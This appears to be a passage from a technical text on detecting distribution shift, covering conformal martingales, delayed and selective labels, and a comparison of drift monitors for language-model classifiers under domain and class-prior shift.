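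Vovk's method is still useful for separating kinds of evidence. On 9,298 scanned digits, an ordinary martingale ended above 10¹⁸. A second martingale, which tests for changes within each digit, reached about 10¹⁰, rising mainly in the last 2,007 images. A third, which tests for changes in the mix of digits, ended higher than the ordinary one.

### Late and missing labels

All these methods depend on how many labels have arrived. If each label takes a year to arrive, a test that needs 59 labels cannot raise an alarm until more than a year after the change. A constant delay doesn't affect the martingale's guarantee, but with a one-year delay, the reactive learner models the concept as it was a year earlier.

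Delays that depend on the label are worse. A lender may learn of a default within months but of a full repayment only when the loan ends. Suppose 10% of loans default, and after a year the lender knows of all the defaults but only 20% of the repayments. Defaults then make up 36% of the known outcomes, even though the concept hasn't changed. The lender can avoid this by waiting until all loans from a period have reached the same age. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new cases in shuffled batches, but shuffling cannot replace the missing repayments.

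Selective labels cause similar errors. If a hospital confirms diagnoses only for high-marker patients, it learns nothing about the low-marker group, which contains 150 of D's 200 ill patients. If doctors instead order tests because of symptoms missing from the record, the labels they obtain can also be misleading. Suppose 60% of high-marker patients are ill, and doctors test 90% of the ill but only 45% of the healthy. Then 75% of the tested patients are ill, which looks like a concept shift.

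### Predicted labels as a stopgap

An operator can count predicted labels while true ones are missing. Saeed and colleagues tried this with two language models that choose among fixed options. Each test stream had 200 ordinary questions followed by 200 that included questions from a shifted source. For class-prior shift, they changed how often each topic occurred in a set of news articles. The table shows detection rates for the smaller and then the larger model when all of the last 200 questions were shifted.

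| Monitor | New domain | Class-prior shift | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 98%, 97% | 0%, 0% | 2%, 5% |
| Distance from familiar inputs | 97%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
| Predicted labels | 97%, 94% | 95%, 99% | 6%, 10% |

The confidence and embedding monitors all detected class-prior shift only 0% to 1% of the time, including in tests where half the questions were shifted. Each article still looked ordinary, and the models were as confident as before. The successful monitor used a chi-squared test to compare the shares of predicted labels in the last 50 questions with their usual shares. It detected the shift after about 36 questions on average.

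An alarm from this test doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. Saeed and colleagues report that class-prior shift did not lower accuracy, but their evidence is mixed. The larger model scored 86% under the strongest imbalance and 91% on ordinary data, though the ordinary data also included other tasks.

The test also doesn't use any true labels, so it would not detect the concept shift at hospital D, where A's model still predicts illness for 25% of patients.
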